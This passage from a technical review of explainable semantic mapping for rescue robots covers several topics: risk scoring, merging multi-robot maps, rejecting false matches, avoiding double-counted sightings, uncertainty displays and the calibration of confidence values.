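- radiation: 1.106 × 0.1 = 0.111

The total is 3.25, and risk accounts for just over half of it. If the software keeps the four parts, it can explain the total by listing them.

The total is hard to interpret without the individual indicator scores. One indicator at 0.95 with the rest at zero gives 2.48, while four indicators at 0.4 give 2.40. The first scene might have strong signs of a survivor and nothing else, while the second might have a little of everything. The total also combines signs of human activity, which are a reason to send someone in, with hazard signs, which are a reason for caution, and laser noise, which mostly means that the robot may be about to get stuck.

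A final S-shaped function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and removes most of the remaining information. With the published constants, a total of zero becomes 0.38, and a total of 0.5 becomes 0.99. A single indicator at 0.35 is enough to reach 0.99. The corridor and both scenes in the last paragraph would all appear as 1.00. If this is the formula the software uses, the final number can do little more than separate "almost nothing" from "something".

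To reduce the effect of false detections, the program takes a weighted average of the last five scores, which are recorded one second apart. The published formula gives the newest score 57% of the weight and the one before it 35%. One false detection can therefore still change the result considerably, and a real hazard stops affecting it within a few seconds of leaving the camera's view.

### What the robot test showed

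Ruan and colleagues drove a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, through a mock disaster site with hazard signs, scattered belongings, the uranium rock and artificial laser noise. The robot had a map beforehand and mostly followed a fixed route. In the first experiment it encountered one feature at a time, and the combined score changed each time. In the zones where they appeared, radiation, noise and human activity each explained about 98% or more of the variation in the score, and risk explained 77%.

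During one run, the score dropped sharply because the robot turned toward a black curtain and its camera lost sight of a hazard sign that was still there. The score describes what the sensors can detect at that moment, so a map should not show it as a property of the place. SymboSLAM avoids this problem by using stored landmarks, although these can be out of date.

The second experiment combined two or three features in 12 arrangements, with five runs of each. The researchers used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, to measure how closely each indicator rose and fell with the combined score. The values ranged from 0.22 to 0.91, and the lowest was for laser noise in a setting with no added noise. The researchers conclude that the score reliably warns of changes in the situation.

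This seems too generous. The program calculates the score from the indicators, so some correlation is guaranteed. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a score that varied only between 0.990 and 0.999 could still produce a high correlation. The test shows that the program responds to its inputs, but not that its score matches what a firefighter would consider important, and the researchers had no earlier data set to compare it with.

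The combined score could have misled a rescue team when radiation, human activity and laser noise were all high. Its correlation was 0.91 with laser noise but only 0.44 with human activity, so an operator watching only the score would mostly have been tracking the condition of the laser. The researchers write that no indicator dominated in this case, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. They never tested all four indicators together, because they had trained the detectors for hazard signs and belongings separately.

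The combined score may still be useful as an alarm to get a busy operator to look at a screen, which should then show the separate indicators and the objects they are based on. When the group tested the idea with operators in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), they displayed three separate indicators and left out the combined score.

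### How far a trace of rules reaches

Rules have practical advantages in this kind of work. A neural network that judged whole areas would need many labelled examples of disaster sites, and Ruan and colleagues know of no data set that covers all their indicators. A hazardous-materials officer can put knowledge directly into a rule and change a weight before the next mission. The officer can also predict what the change will do, at least if the formula is as simple as these.

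Colelough argues that ontologies make a system explainable, interpretable and predictable. But the trace covers only what happens after the detector assigns a label. If the detector mistakes a damaged warehouse for an apartment block, the program will report that the area is residential and give the apartment block as the reason.

Removing landmarks one at a time has a similar limit, since it can test only what the detector found. If the detector missed the apartment block, the trace would show the tree and the bus stop as the reasons for "non-urban", with no sign that anything was missing. To notice the gap, the commander would again need a record of what the cameras had covered.

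The trace also doesn't justify the rules. It can show that a bus stop has a closeness of 0.5 to "residential", but not why the value isn't 0.3. Someone should record who chose each value and why. It would also help to recalculate with slightly different values. If an area changes type when one value moves from 0.5 to 0.45, the screen should present the judgement as a close call.

A buyer can ask for a display that works backwards from the area type. It would show the winning type and the runner-up, then the landmarks whose removal would change the result, then the pictures used to identify those landmarks. In the invented segment, the commander would reach the picture labelled as an apartment block in two steps. She could recognise that it shows a warehouse, correct the label and see the area type change.

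The maker should also test the detector and the rule separately. People who know the site can label the objects by hand, and the rule can then classify the areas from those labels. If the results are poor, the ontology or the scoring needs work. If they are good but become poor with the detector's labels, the maker should spend money on the detector, because a better ontology will not help.

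## Combining maps from several robots

The commander can trace an area's type back to a picture only if the software that merged the robots' maps recorded which robot saw what. Merging turns several maps that partly disagree into one clean map, but it loses information, including what the swarm experts asked about most: how many robots saw an object and whether any of them disagreed.

Suppose the supervisor now has three robots in the building. Robot A is in the north corridor, robot B entered through a loading door on the far side, and robot C is following A.

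### Aligning the maps

Each robot measures positions from its own starting point, so "ten metres ahead" is a different place on each map. Before the software can compare the maps, it has to find the shift and rotation that fit one onto another.

SymboSLAM avoids the problem by assuming that the control agent knows where each robot started. Colelough describes each robot's map as beginning at the point (0, 0), and the control agent then moves that map to the robot's true starting position on the shared map. The starting direction matters too. If a rescuer sets robot B down three degrees off the assumed heading, an object 100 metres away appears about five metres out of place.

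*Markerless Robot Detection and 6D Pose Estimation for Multi-Agent SLAM* (2026) contrasts two ways to align the maps when the robots' starting positions are unknown. One robot can detect another with its camera and estimate where it is, which requires the robots to meet. They don't have to meet if the software instead recognises a place that both have visited, but this can go wrong when two places look alike.

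The merged floor plan looks the same whichever method the software used to align the maps, so the supervisor cannot see whether the position of robot B's half of the building depends on a carefully set starting position, one sighting of robot A, or forty places that both robots mapped. The system therefore has to store the method, the time of the alignment, the shift and rotation, and the matches used to calculate them. The screen should show B's map separately until the system has aligned it.

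### Rejecting false matches between robots

A match between two robots' maps works like a loop closure but is harder to check. Within one robot's map, the software already has a rough estimate of the robot's position, so it can reject a match to a corridor 80 metres away. *SGM-SLAM* (2026) points out that software comparing maps from different robots has no such estimate.

According to *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026), recent neural networks match images from almost any viewpoint with confidence, which makes it harder to tell which matches are valid. The paper's preferred remedy is to divide the number of points the network matches between two robots' images by the number it matches between images along one robot's own path. A low ratio suggests a false match.

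A few false matches between robots' maps can ruin the combined map, just as a few false loop closures can ruin a single robot's map. In tests for *CU-Multi* (2025), a dataset for teams of robots, wrong loop closures caused a four-robot mapping system called DiSCo-SLAM to fail in one of four runs at one site and two of five at another.

*Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) found that a stricter matching test loses correct matches along with false ones. The loss matters most when robots explore mostly different areas, because they have few places in common. Some back ends can tolerate a number of false matches, but they often take several seconds where a standard one takes milliseconds.

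Another option is to check the matches against each other. Every match between robots A and B implies a particular way of fitting their maps together, and all the correct matches should imply roughly the same one. Suppose the software finds four:

| Place that both robots seem to have seen | Implied starting point of B on A's map | Implied rotation of B's map |
|---|---|---|
| Loading door | 31 m east, 12 m north | 92° |
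| Stairwell | 30 m east, 13 m north | 90° |
| Pump room | 32 m east, 12 m north | 91° |
| Corridor junction | 4 m east, 40 m north | 271° |

The first three agree, so the junction is probably a different one that looks similar. *OrthoMark* (Li, 2026) applies this check to laser scans. The program accepts a match only if it agrees, within 10 metres and 10 degrees, with the best-supported alignment for that pair of robots. At least three matches must support that alignment. Symmetrical places, such as a square with similar buildings on opposite sides, tend to produce false matches rotated by about 180 degrees. Neighbouring scans repeat the mistake and so appear to confirm each other, so the program compares matches from the robots' whole paths.

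Li tested the method in Swarm-SLAM, an existing multi-robot system. In one recording, the robots passed the same places only in opposite or oblique directions, and the system's original front end could verify no matches between them. With OrthoMark, the system found 980 and built one joint map with a position error of 2.0 metres. Across the tests, OrthoMark found up to 5.5 times as many matches between robots. These gains come from the whole method, which also recognises places better, not just from the consistency check.

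The check could still fail in a building with two nearly identical wings, because the false matches might form the largest consistent group if the robots share few other places. Ten metres is also a wide tolerance indoors and could let through a match to the room next door. The method estimates position and heading only in the horizontal plane, so a team would need to test it separately in a building whose floors all have the same layout.

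In the merged map, an alignment supported by 12 matches, with nine supporting a rival, looks the same as one supported by 980 matches with no rival. To tell them apart, the supervisor needs to see the rejected matches as well as the accepted ones. Checking a match also requires the full scan. Li's robots broadcast a summary of 6 to 7 kilobytes for each stored scan, whereas Swarm-SLAM sends a point cloud of 38 to 69 kilobytes for each candidate match. The smaller summaries help on a weak radio link, but if the full scan stays on robot B and a roof collapses on the robot, nobody can check the match afterwards.

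### Merging entries and settling conflicts

Once the maps share a coordinate frame, the software has to identify which landmarks represent the same object. SymboSLAM's control agent compares each new landmark with those already on the shared map within a set radius. If the labels are similar, it merges the two landmarks, averages their positions and keeps the label with the higher confidence.

If the labels are not similar, the control agent either adds the new landmark as a separate entry or sets it aside in storage, depending on how close it is to the landmark already on the map and how confident the detector was. When more than two stored landmarks lie close together and have similar labels, the agent overturns the entry on the map.

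The table applies this rule to invented reports about the marker at the end of the supervisor's corridor. In this example, the control agent sets aside each conflicting report. Positions are distances along the corridor.

| Report | What the merged map shows |
|---|---|
| Robot A: "person", 0.80, at 10.0 m | "Person", 0.80, at 10.0 m |
| Robot B: "person", 0.60, at 10.4 m | "Person", 0.80, at 10.2 m |
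| Robot C: "coat", 0.70, at 10.2 m | No change |
| Robot B, from closer: "coat", 0.65, at 10.3 m | No change |
| Robot B again: "coat", 0.65, at 10.3 m | "Coat" |

After the second report, two robots agree, but the map looks almost the same as it did after the first. After the fourth, the most recent reports from B and C both contradict A, but the screen still shows a person at 0.80. The fifth report then changes the label without warning. The rule does not require the three reports to come from different robots, so a single robot that passed the coat three times could overturn the entry.

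The rule also makes an object's position on the map depend on the order of the reports. It averages the existing entry with each new report, so the latest report always gets half the weight. If robots place an object at 10.0, 10.4 and 11.4 metres, in that order, the map puts it at 10.8 metres. In the reverse order, the same reports put it at 10.45 metres. Storing the number of reports would let the program calculate the true average, 10.6 metres, and would also give the supervisor the count she is missing.

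Keeping the more confident label favours whichever robot has the most overconfident detector. It can also remove a warning. If the ontology treats "gas cylinder" and "fire extinguisher" as similar, a cylinder reported with 0.60 confidence disappears when another robot reports an extinguisher with 0.70. For hazards and people, it would be safer to keep both labels until someone has checked.

Some robots learn their own categories during the mission instead of using a shared list. One robot's category 3 might then correspond to another's category 9, and the software has to match the categories before it can merge the maps. *Multi-Robot Distributed Semantic Mapping in Unfamiliar Environments* (2021) tested a method for doing this in simulation with up to 12 robots. As more robots contributed, the quality of the merged map rose from about 10% below that of a single robot's map to about 10% above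 it, and 12 robots covered the area in a twelfth of the time. The list of matched categories belongs in the record too, because one wrong match would mislabel every object in that category.

### Counting the same sighting twice

Unlike many other systems, SymboSLAM does not raise its confidence values when robots agree. The other systems do so with the Bayesian update described earlier for several views from one robot. With several robots, that update can count one sighting twice if it reaches the map by two routes.

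Suppose robot A sees a shape and labels it "person" with a probability of 0.70. It sends the label to robot B, which adds it to its own map. Both robots then report to the supervisor's computer, which treats the reports as independent. With even starting odds, the calculation is:

- odds from each report: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33
- fused odds: 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44
- fused probability: 5.44 / 6.44 = 0.84

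The marker's probability has risen from 0.70 to 0.84 without a second observation. If robot C passes on the same label, the probability reaches 0.93.

*Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) describes a method that prevents this by keeping each robot's conclusions separate. A robot can pass on information from other robots, but the receiver stores it under the name of the robot that observed it and filters out old information. The program then builds the combined estimate from these separate conclusions, so A's sighting counts once even if it arrives by three routes.

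If two robots each report 0.70, the software cannot tell from those probabilities alone whether the robots took separate pictures or used copies of the same one. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the general case and concludes that a system needs provenance, a record of where each output came from. The paper studies robots that hand objects to people, but the same reasoning applies to map labels.

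The PACT method groups outputs that share an origin. Within each group, it keeps only the lowest level of support for each option, then adds up the support from different groups. Suppose three programs analyse the same picture from robot A and give "person" 3, 2.5 and 2 units of support, while a separate picture from robot B gives it 2. PACT counts 2 + 2 = 4 units, whereas simple addition would give 9.5.

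When Jin and colleagues made up to eight copies of each output, none of PACT's 720 responses changed. PACT's rule takes the lowest value, which copying can't change, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Surprisingly, in four of 12 tests on a handwriting dataset, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of probability quality, but it made the system worse at separating safe predictions from risky ones. A buyer therefore can't rule out double counting from a system's accuracy scores.

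A mapping team should borrow PACT's grouping but not the way its main setting treats missing outputs. That setting counts a missing output as zero, which reduces the support from its whole group to zero. This is a sensible precaution before a robot hands someone an object, but in a search, one crashed program could erase a casualty from the map.

The simplest form of provenance for a map is an identifier for each original reading, made up of the robot, the sensor and the time. Every copy of the reading, and every label derived from it, carries the same identifier. If the reports from A and B both carry the identifier of A's picture from 14:07, the software counts one sighting and the marker's probability stays at 0.70. If B took its own picture at 14:11, the software counts two sightings, and a higher probability may be justified.

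Even then, 0.84 may be too high. If both robots use the same detector, both may mistake the same coat for a person. Jin and colleagues caution that separate origins do not guarantee independence. A label such as "2 robots, 2 directions, same detector" would help the supervisor judge how much to trust the agreement.

### Showing individual robots or the whole team

A display can show every robot and its reports, or summarise the team. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in a simulation where one person supervised four groups of 200 drones. Each group twice searched a city for the most valuable of several targets and moved there. The drones could choose a target themselves, but the person could tell a group to investigate a target, abandon it or settle on it.

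One display showed all 800 drones as moving symbols. The other showed one icon per group, shaded to indicate how many drones were searching, favouring a target, committed to it or moving there. Both had pop-up windows with further details. During the trials, participants answered 12 questions that tested their situation awareness. The analysis covered 28 people for each display.

| Average result | Individual drones | Group icons |
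|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Perception questions | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension questions | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection questions | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Decisions that chose the best target | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Time per decision | 4.32 minutes | 3.97 minutes |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 62.1 | 57.1 |

In simulations without a person, the drones chose the best target about 74% of the time. People who watched individual drones therefore barely improved on the drones' own choices, while those who saw group icons improved on them considerably.

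The comparison was not randomised. Students and others at Oregon State University used the display of individual drones, while participants at Vanderbilt University used the group icons in a separate study with different software. The two sets of participants did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning or gaming experience, but other differences between the participants or the studies could explain part of the gap. The group icons also had disadvantages, as participants who used them reported significantly higher mental demand and more often told a group to abandon the best target.

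They also relied heavily on the pop-up windows. A target's icon showed how strongly its main supporters favoured it but not which group they belonged to, so participants had to open a window to find out. Roundtree and colleagues suggest adding the group's identity to the icon. The "person" marker on a merged map also doesn't show which robots support it, and "A and B agree, C disagrees" would fit beside it.

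The result is strongest for large swarms. With three robots, the supervisor can easily follow each one, and a button that shows only robot B's map would help her see what B contributed. The study's questions were also about what the drones were doing, not the evidence for a map, so the study supports starting with a summary but does not show what the summary should contain.

### When several people share the robots

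A rescue may have several operators as well as several robots, and each operator needs to know what the others are doing. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, asked 18 students to work in pairs, using tablets to direct nine real robots that pushed objects to a goal. Each pair tried four displays. One gave no feedback, one put information on the robots in the camera view, one put it in panels at the edges of the screen, and one did both.

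Participants ranked the combined display highest and found it best for understanding their partner's intentions and actions, but the number of points they scored did not differ significantly between displays. Each pair played four times and improved with practice, which may have hidden a small effect. Nine pairs are also too few to rule one out. Overall trust was highest with the panels alone.

*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) moved the task to a simulation that 48 participants controlled through a web browser. Fourteen of them compared displays, and they again preferred the combined one, though their scores again did not differ significantly. Another 14 compared ways of communicating. Talking helped them understand their partner, while the display was better for understanding the robots, and they liked having both.

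The remaining 20 participants worked with delayed screens, which updated every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. Pairs finished fastest when both screens were quick and slowest when both were slow. When only one was slow, the partners differed significantly in how well they understood the robots and how much they trusted the system. Delays in a collapsed building or a mine can be far longer, so a rescuer and a commander may be looking at maps merged at different times. Each screen should therefore show the map's version and which robots' data have arrived, so that two people who disagree can first check whether they are looking at the same map.

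### Keeping the history of a merged map

Most explanation tools cover only a single decision. Woodgate and colleagues argued in 2026 that this is not enough for systems with several agents, because one agent's action changes what the others do later. They proposed explanations that span several steps and show how earlier actions affected later ones, including those of other agents.

A merged map shows why this matters. Suppose the following happens in the supervisor's building:

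- **14:12** The software matches a doorway seen by robot A with one seen by robot B, and joins their maps.
- **14:12** Two "person" markers now lie within the merging radius, and the software combines them into one.
- **14:13** Robot C, on its way to the second person, turns back because the map no longer shows anyone there.
- **14:20** The supervisor compares the pictures and rejects the doorway match.

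At 14:15, the system could truthfully explain the marker by reporting that two robots had seen a person there, but the supervisor would not learn that a second marker had disappeared or that robot C had abandoned a search as a result. A list of changes sorted by time would include all the events, but she would have to work out how they were connected.

The change history should therefore link each change to its cause and its effects, including the robots' movements. When the supervisor rejects the match, the software can then separate the maps, restore the second marker and warn her that nobody has searched that room. It can do this only if it kept both original sightings when it merged them. Restoring the map doesn't recover the seven minutes lost since robot C turned back, so the warning is more urgent than the correction.

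Woodgate and colleagues distinguish groups that act on a joint plan from groups whose members act individually. They suggest explaining a joint plan by the group's intentions, and individual actions by the chain of causes behind them. A merging rule combined the robots' reports of a person, so the robots did not decide anything together. "The team identified a person" would therefore be misleading. An explanation such as "A and B each reported a person, and the software merged the reports at 14:12" gives the supervisor two pictures to compare.

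The argument comes from a review of earlier research, not an experiment, so it is unclear how much history an operator can use under pressure. A reasonable starting point is to alert her only when a change affects a marker or route she has already acted on, and to show the rest of the history when she asks.

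## Showing where the map may be wrong

In the last example, the supervisor discovered at 14:20 that the software had joined two maps wrongly at 14:12. A display that marks doubtful parts of the map as they appear could have prompted her to check sooner. She needs to tell four kinds of doubt apart because each needs a different response. Someone has to visit unexplored space, and conflicting readings need another look from a different angle. A robot that has drifted should return to a place it has already mapped, and an old entry needs a new observation.

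| Kind of doubt | Cause | Measure | A way to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplored space | No sensor has covered the spot | An observation count of zero | Plain grey, with the reason on request |
| Conflicting evidence | Readings disagree, for example at glass, thin edges or moving objects | Separate counts of readings for and against | Hatching, with the readings on request |
| Position drift | Small motion errors add up | Expected position error relative to a chosen place | An ellipse around the marker, with a distance in metres |
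| Out-of-date content | Something may have moved since the last look | Time since the last clear view, and how easily such things move | Fading, with the time of the last sighting |

### Two cells that both read 0.5

An occupancy map usually stores a cell's probability p as log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so that the software can add evidence instead of multiplying it. Each new reading updates the cell like this:

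L(new) = L(old) + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability that the cell is occupied, given only the new reading and even starting odds. *OHM* (2022), which describes mapping software for graphics processors, gives the added term as the logarithm of the ratio between the reading's likelihood if the cell is occupied and its likelihood if the cell is empty. L rises when the laser beam ends in the cell (a hit) and falls when the beam passes through it (a miss). The probability is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

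Suppose no sensor has covered cell A, while cell B has had one hit with q = 0.7 and one miss with q = 0.3.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.847 − 0.847 = 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Observation count | 0 | 2 |
| Explanation for the operator | No sensor has covered this spot | One reading found something solid here and one did not |

The two cells have the same probability, so the display also needs the observation count to distinguish them. Some software treats them the same. *Unknown area exploration for robots with energy constraints* (2022) labels every cell with log-odds of exactly zero "unknown", so both cells would be grey. A screen that paints every cell with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 grey has the same problem, but with many more cells.

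A total count of hits and misses is sometimes not enough. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) uses a common setting in which a hit adds 2.0 to L, a miss subtracts 0.5, and the software caps L at ±10. Suppose a closed door produces 40 hits in one cell. L reaches the cap after five hits and stays there. The door then opens, and 20 misses bring L back to zero. Another cell, at the edge of a metal grille, gets a steady mixture of 12 hits and 48 misses, which also brings L to zero. Both cells now have a probability of 0.5 and a count of 60, but the first has changed, while the second has had conflicting readings throughout. The system therefore needs separate counts of hits and misses, with the time of the latest of each.

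Another approach, Dempster–Shafer theory, replaces the probability with three numbers that add up to one: support for "occupied", support for "free", and an uncommitted share. Cell A would have 0, 0 and 1. With Berlenko and Krinkin's conversion, cell B would have about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. The theory also gives a conflict value, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for cell B's two readings.

Berlenko and Krinkin compared the two approaches in simulation and on laser scans from two real buildings, after matching them so that a single reading had the same effect in both. Ordinary log-odds classified 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points more of the cells correctly, although a different way of matching changed which approach did better on some other measures. Adding an observation count to the log-odds map did not change its occupancy estimates. An engineer who judges maps only by accuracy would see no reason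 to keep the count, so a buyer who wants the explanation has to ask for it.

Hatching every disputed cell would clutter the screen. When the researchers split one robot's scans into two sets and merged the resulting maps, 35% of the boundary cells conflicted to some degree in one building and 13% in the other, though both buildings were ordinary and intact. It would make sense to hatch only strong conflicts, or those across a planned route.

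Unexplored space can also be hard to recognise if software fills it in. In *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020) used a neural network to estimate parts of a map, then used the uncommitted share to mark cells that no geometric measurement had confirmed. A supervisor should see that mark before sending anyone across a floor that the network has only estimated.

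Newer maps often store some of the numbers needed to show where they may be wrong. *ContraMap* (2026) adds an "uncertain" output that is high in places the robot has not observed, although a single value may not distinguish unseen places from those where the evidence conflicts. *OpenSplatGraph* (2026) stores more for each small cube of space, including an observation count, an accumulated confidence and a score for how much the semantic evidence disagrees. The software uses these values to decide how much to trust new evidence, and a display could use them too.

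### How drift builds up and why the map jumps

Errors in heading usually do more damage than errors in distance, because each one tilts the rest of the path. Berlenko and Krinkin's simulated robots moved about 0.36 metres per step, with a typical error of 2 centimetres in distance and 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) in heading. Over 200 steps along a straight 72-metre corridor, the distance errors would add up to about 0.28 metres, while the heading errors would put the robot about 2.9 metres off to one side. In a corridor twice as long, the sideways error would be nearly three times as large.

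SLAM software can estimate this uncertainty, and a display can draw it as an ellipse around the robot or a marker. In the 72-metre corridor, an ellipse meant to contain the true position 95% of the time would extend about seven metres to each side, and even that could be too small. Gammelli and colleagues warn that one common type of filter can give inconsistent uncertainty estimates, because it repeatedly approximates curved relationships with straight lines and the errors accumulate. The software also usually calculates the ellipse as if it had made no false matches.

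The size of the ellipse depends on the reference point. The "person" marker may be three metres off relative to the entrance but only ten centimetres off relative to the nearest door, because the robot measured the person and the door together. The three-metre error matters to a team drilling through from the floor above, but a rescuer walking down the corridor can ignore it and look for the third door on the left. The screen should therefore let the supervisor choose the reference point.

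A loop closure makes the map jump because the back end corrects the whole path at once. Suppose the robot drives a loop in 20 equal stages and returns to its starting point, but its estimated position is two metres east of there. If all the stages are equally reliable and the match is exact, the back end corrects each stage by 0.1 metres. These corrections add up along the path, so the map moves by 0.5 metres at the fifth stage and 1.5 metres at the fifteenth. Walls mapped late in the loop therefore jump visibly, while those mapped at the beginning hardly move.

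A useful message would give the cause, the largest movement and the effect on anything the supervisor is using. It might report that at 14:31 the robot recognised the entrance hall, that the far end of the corridor moved 1.5 metres west on the map, and that the "person" marker moved with it and is still beside the same door. The display could keep the old walls as a faint outline for a minute and show the two pictures that the software matched. If the pictures show different places, the supervisor needs a way to reject the match, as with false matches between robots.

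The size of the jump can also indicate an error. A two-metre correction is unremarkable if the expected error was 1.5 metres, but if the expected error was 0.3 metres, either the ellipse was far too small or the match is false, and the screen should prompt the supervisor to check the match. This format is a proposal, and a team should try it with operators before relying on it.

### When an entry may be out of date

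The age of an entry means little without some idea of how easily the object moves. A wall last seen 20 minutes ago is probably still there, but a casualty may not be. In *Vision-Language-Motion Maps* (Ghosh and Shakya, 2026), an AI model estimates once for each category of object how likely it is to be movable. The software also compares pairs of images to measure whether each object has moved, allowing for depth measurements getting worse with distance. It stores both results for each object and classes the object as moving, movable but still, or static.

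The two sources provide different information. In simulated rooms with 67 objects, six of which moved, the full system identified what was moving with an average precision of 1.00, a perfect score. The estimate of movability alone scored 0.30, and a map based only on appearance scored 0.10. Real recordings were much harder, with motion-detection scores ranging from 0.13 to 0.48 across six of them. Allowing for depth error reduced false alarms about distant, still surfaces in all six, from 98.5% to 13.4% in one recording but only from 67.2% to 64.9% in another.

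Ghosh and Shakya's "moving" label means that the object moved at some point during mapping. The software takes the median of all its observations of the object, so answering a question about the present requires a new observation. A screen should therefore label the object "has moved" and keep showing when it was last seen. The wording of a question also matters, because the program relies on picking out key phrases. It interpreted 24 of 30 test questions correctly and failed on negation. If it recognises no phrase about motion, it searches by appearance alone without telling the supervisor, who could then get an answer to a question she did not ask.

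A display could fade markers for people within minutes and markers for walls within hours. Designers would need to adjust these rates for damaged buildings, where a concrete beam that a model classifies as static may be about to fall.

### Systems that predict their own failures

Some mapping systems learn which sensor readings are likely to be unreliable. In an early example, introspective visual SLAM (*IV-SLAM*), Rabiee and Biswas (2020) trained a neural network to predict which parts of a camera image would give unreliable position measurements. They ran an existing program, ORB-SLAM, on recorded images and used a separate lidar system to discard frames in which ORB-SLAM had lost accuracy. In the remaining frames, they measured how far each visual feature appeared from where the map predicted it. The network learned to predict these errors from the image alone, without hand-labeled training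 images.

During a mission, the system takes fewer features from the parts of the image that the network rates as unreliable, and it gives those features less weight. Rabiee and Biswas trained and tested it on recordings of a small wheeled robot driving more than seven kilometres on a university campus. The average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 to 621 metres, and the error in measured movement fell from 9.20% to 5.85%. On KITTI, an easier public dataset of driving scenes, the network did not change the movement error.

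The network had learned to mark the robot's own shadow, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians as unreliable. Its predictions form an image that could be shown to a supervisor, who could then see that a reflection on a wet floor is causing the robot trouble. Rabiee and Biswas used the predictions only to improve tracking and did not show them to operators. The training and test recordings came from the same campus, so smoke and rubble would be new conditions for the network. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) extended the idea to robot perception more generally.

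More recent systems apply similar ideas to labels. *E2-BKI* (2025) suppresses uncertain predictions when it maps off-road terrain, which helped it preserve the edges of puddles. This is useful for driving. In a search, however, the uncertain prediction may be the only sighting of a casualty, so the system should keep a list of what it suppressed. *PSG-Nav* (2026) describes a robot that checks a possible find against past experience and keeps exploring if the find looks doubtful. Without an explanation, a supervisor might think the robot had ignored a person.

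A prediction of failure has to be tested separately from the label's probability. *Invascal* (2026) does this for a network that labels lidar scans, using entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the categories. It finds that such predictions are usually harder to calibrate than the probabilities. Confidence and entropy can also seem to contradict each other, so a screen should not call both "certainty". If a network gives "person" 0.9 and "coat" 0.1, its confidence is 90%, but one minus the entropy is only 53%.

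### Explaining a failure to someone who is not an expert

A warning helps only if the operator can work out what went wrong and what to do. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested this with a simulated robot that moved objects from a table to a kitchen counter. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes before receiving any explanations, because those people were probably not novices. The remaining 70 each saw six failures without an explanation and then 12 more under one of five conditions.

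The first group received no explanations. The second learned only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. The third also learned why, for example that something was hiding the object. The fourth and fifth groups received the same explanations as the second and third, respectively, plus the last step the robot had completed. Everyone had to identify the cause of each failure and choose a solution.

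People identified the cause of a failure significantly better when the explanation included the reason than when they got no explanation (p = 0.0012) or were told only which action failed (p = 0.014). They also chose better solutions than with no explanation (p = 0.007). Including the last completed step also helped people identify the cause (p = 0.003 against no explanation). Das and colleagues conclude that combining the reason with the last completed step works best. The combination was especially valuable for internal faults, which people could not see in the pictures.

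In a second study, with 41 people after exclusions, a neural network generated explanations for failures in an office that was not in its training data. Participants who read them identified the causes significantly better than those who got no explanations. The improvement in choosing solutions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The researchers found no significant difference between the network's explanations and hand-written ones, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that the two are equally good. Across ten training runs, the network produced the right explanation about 82% of the time on average, and a wrong explanation on a rescue map could send someone to the wrong place.

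Explanations with similar content would probably work for maps. For example, the robot could report that it mapped the corridor as far as the second door but lost its position there because dust blocked the camera. This would be a better message than "Mapping error." Das and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people gave better help when a robot made a specific request and told them what to do. The robot could therefore also suggest that the operator drive it back to the door.

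The numbers do not apply to map errors. The participants knew that the robot had failed, because it had stopped, whereas a wrong map can look normal. Each failure also had only one cause, from a list of six, while a misplaced wall may result from drift combined with a false match. The participants took part from home and had no one's safety to consider.

### Checking whether the confidence values are right

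A map's confidence values are calibrated if they match how often the map is right. Roughly 90% of the markers displayed at about 90% confidence should be correct. After an exercise, for example, an evaluator can check this by grouping the markers by displayed confidence and counting how many in each group match what is really there.

| Displayed confidence | Markers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
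|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| About 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of markers in each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The important finding, which this total doesn't show, is that the supervisor should treat "90%" as 70%.

An average error over the whole map can also hide errors in rare categories. Suppose a map has 980 perfectly calibrated entries for walls and floors, and 20 "person" markers shown at 90% confidence, of which only ten are correct. The "person" markers are overconfident by 0.40, but they make up only 2% of the map, so the overall calibration error is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. Marques and colleagues therefore calculate the error for each true category and average the results, so that each category counts equally. An operator sees only the displayed label, so a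 rescue team should also check the error for each displayed label, starting with "person".

A map can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A detector that gives every shape a 2% chance of being a person could be perfectly calibrated in a building where 2% of the shapes are people, but it would not help anyone find the people.

As described earlier, calibrating the network on single images barely helps the finished map. Marques and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the network to make the finished map as well calibrated as possible. In tests on 100 indoor scenes, the map's calibration error fell from 0.451 to 0.176 with one network and from 0.292 to 0.177 with another. But the first network's error on single images rose from 0.124 to 0.546, so a maker that uses this method should not display the adjusted percentages next to individual images.

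More recent results are also mixed. Ghosh and Shakya's confidence values for motion were too high, with an error of 0.30. After they corrected the values using recordings from one laboratory, the error on another laboratory's recordings was 0.10, a large improvement that still left the values off by ten percentage points on average in ordinary indoor scenes. *E2-BKI* had the best Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth) on two of three outdoor datasets.

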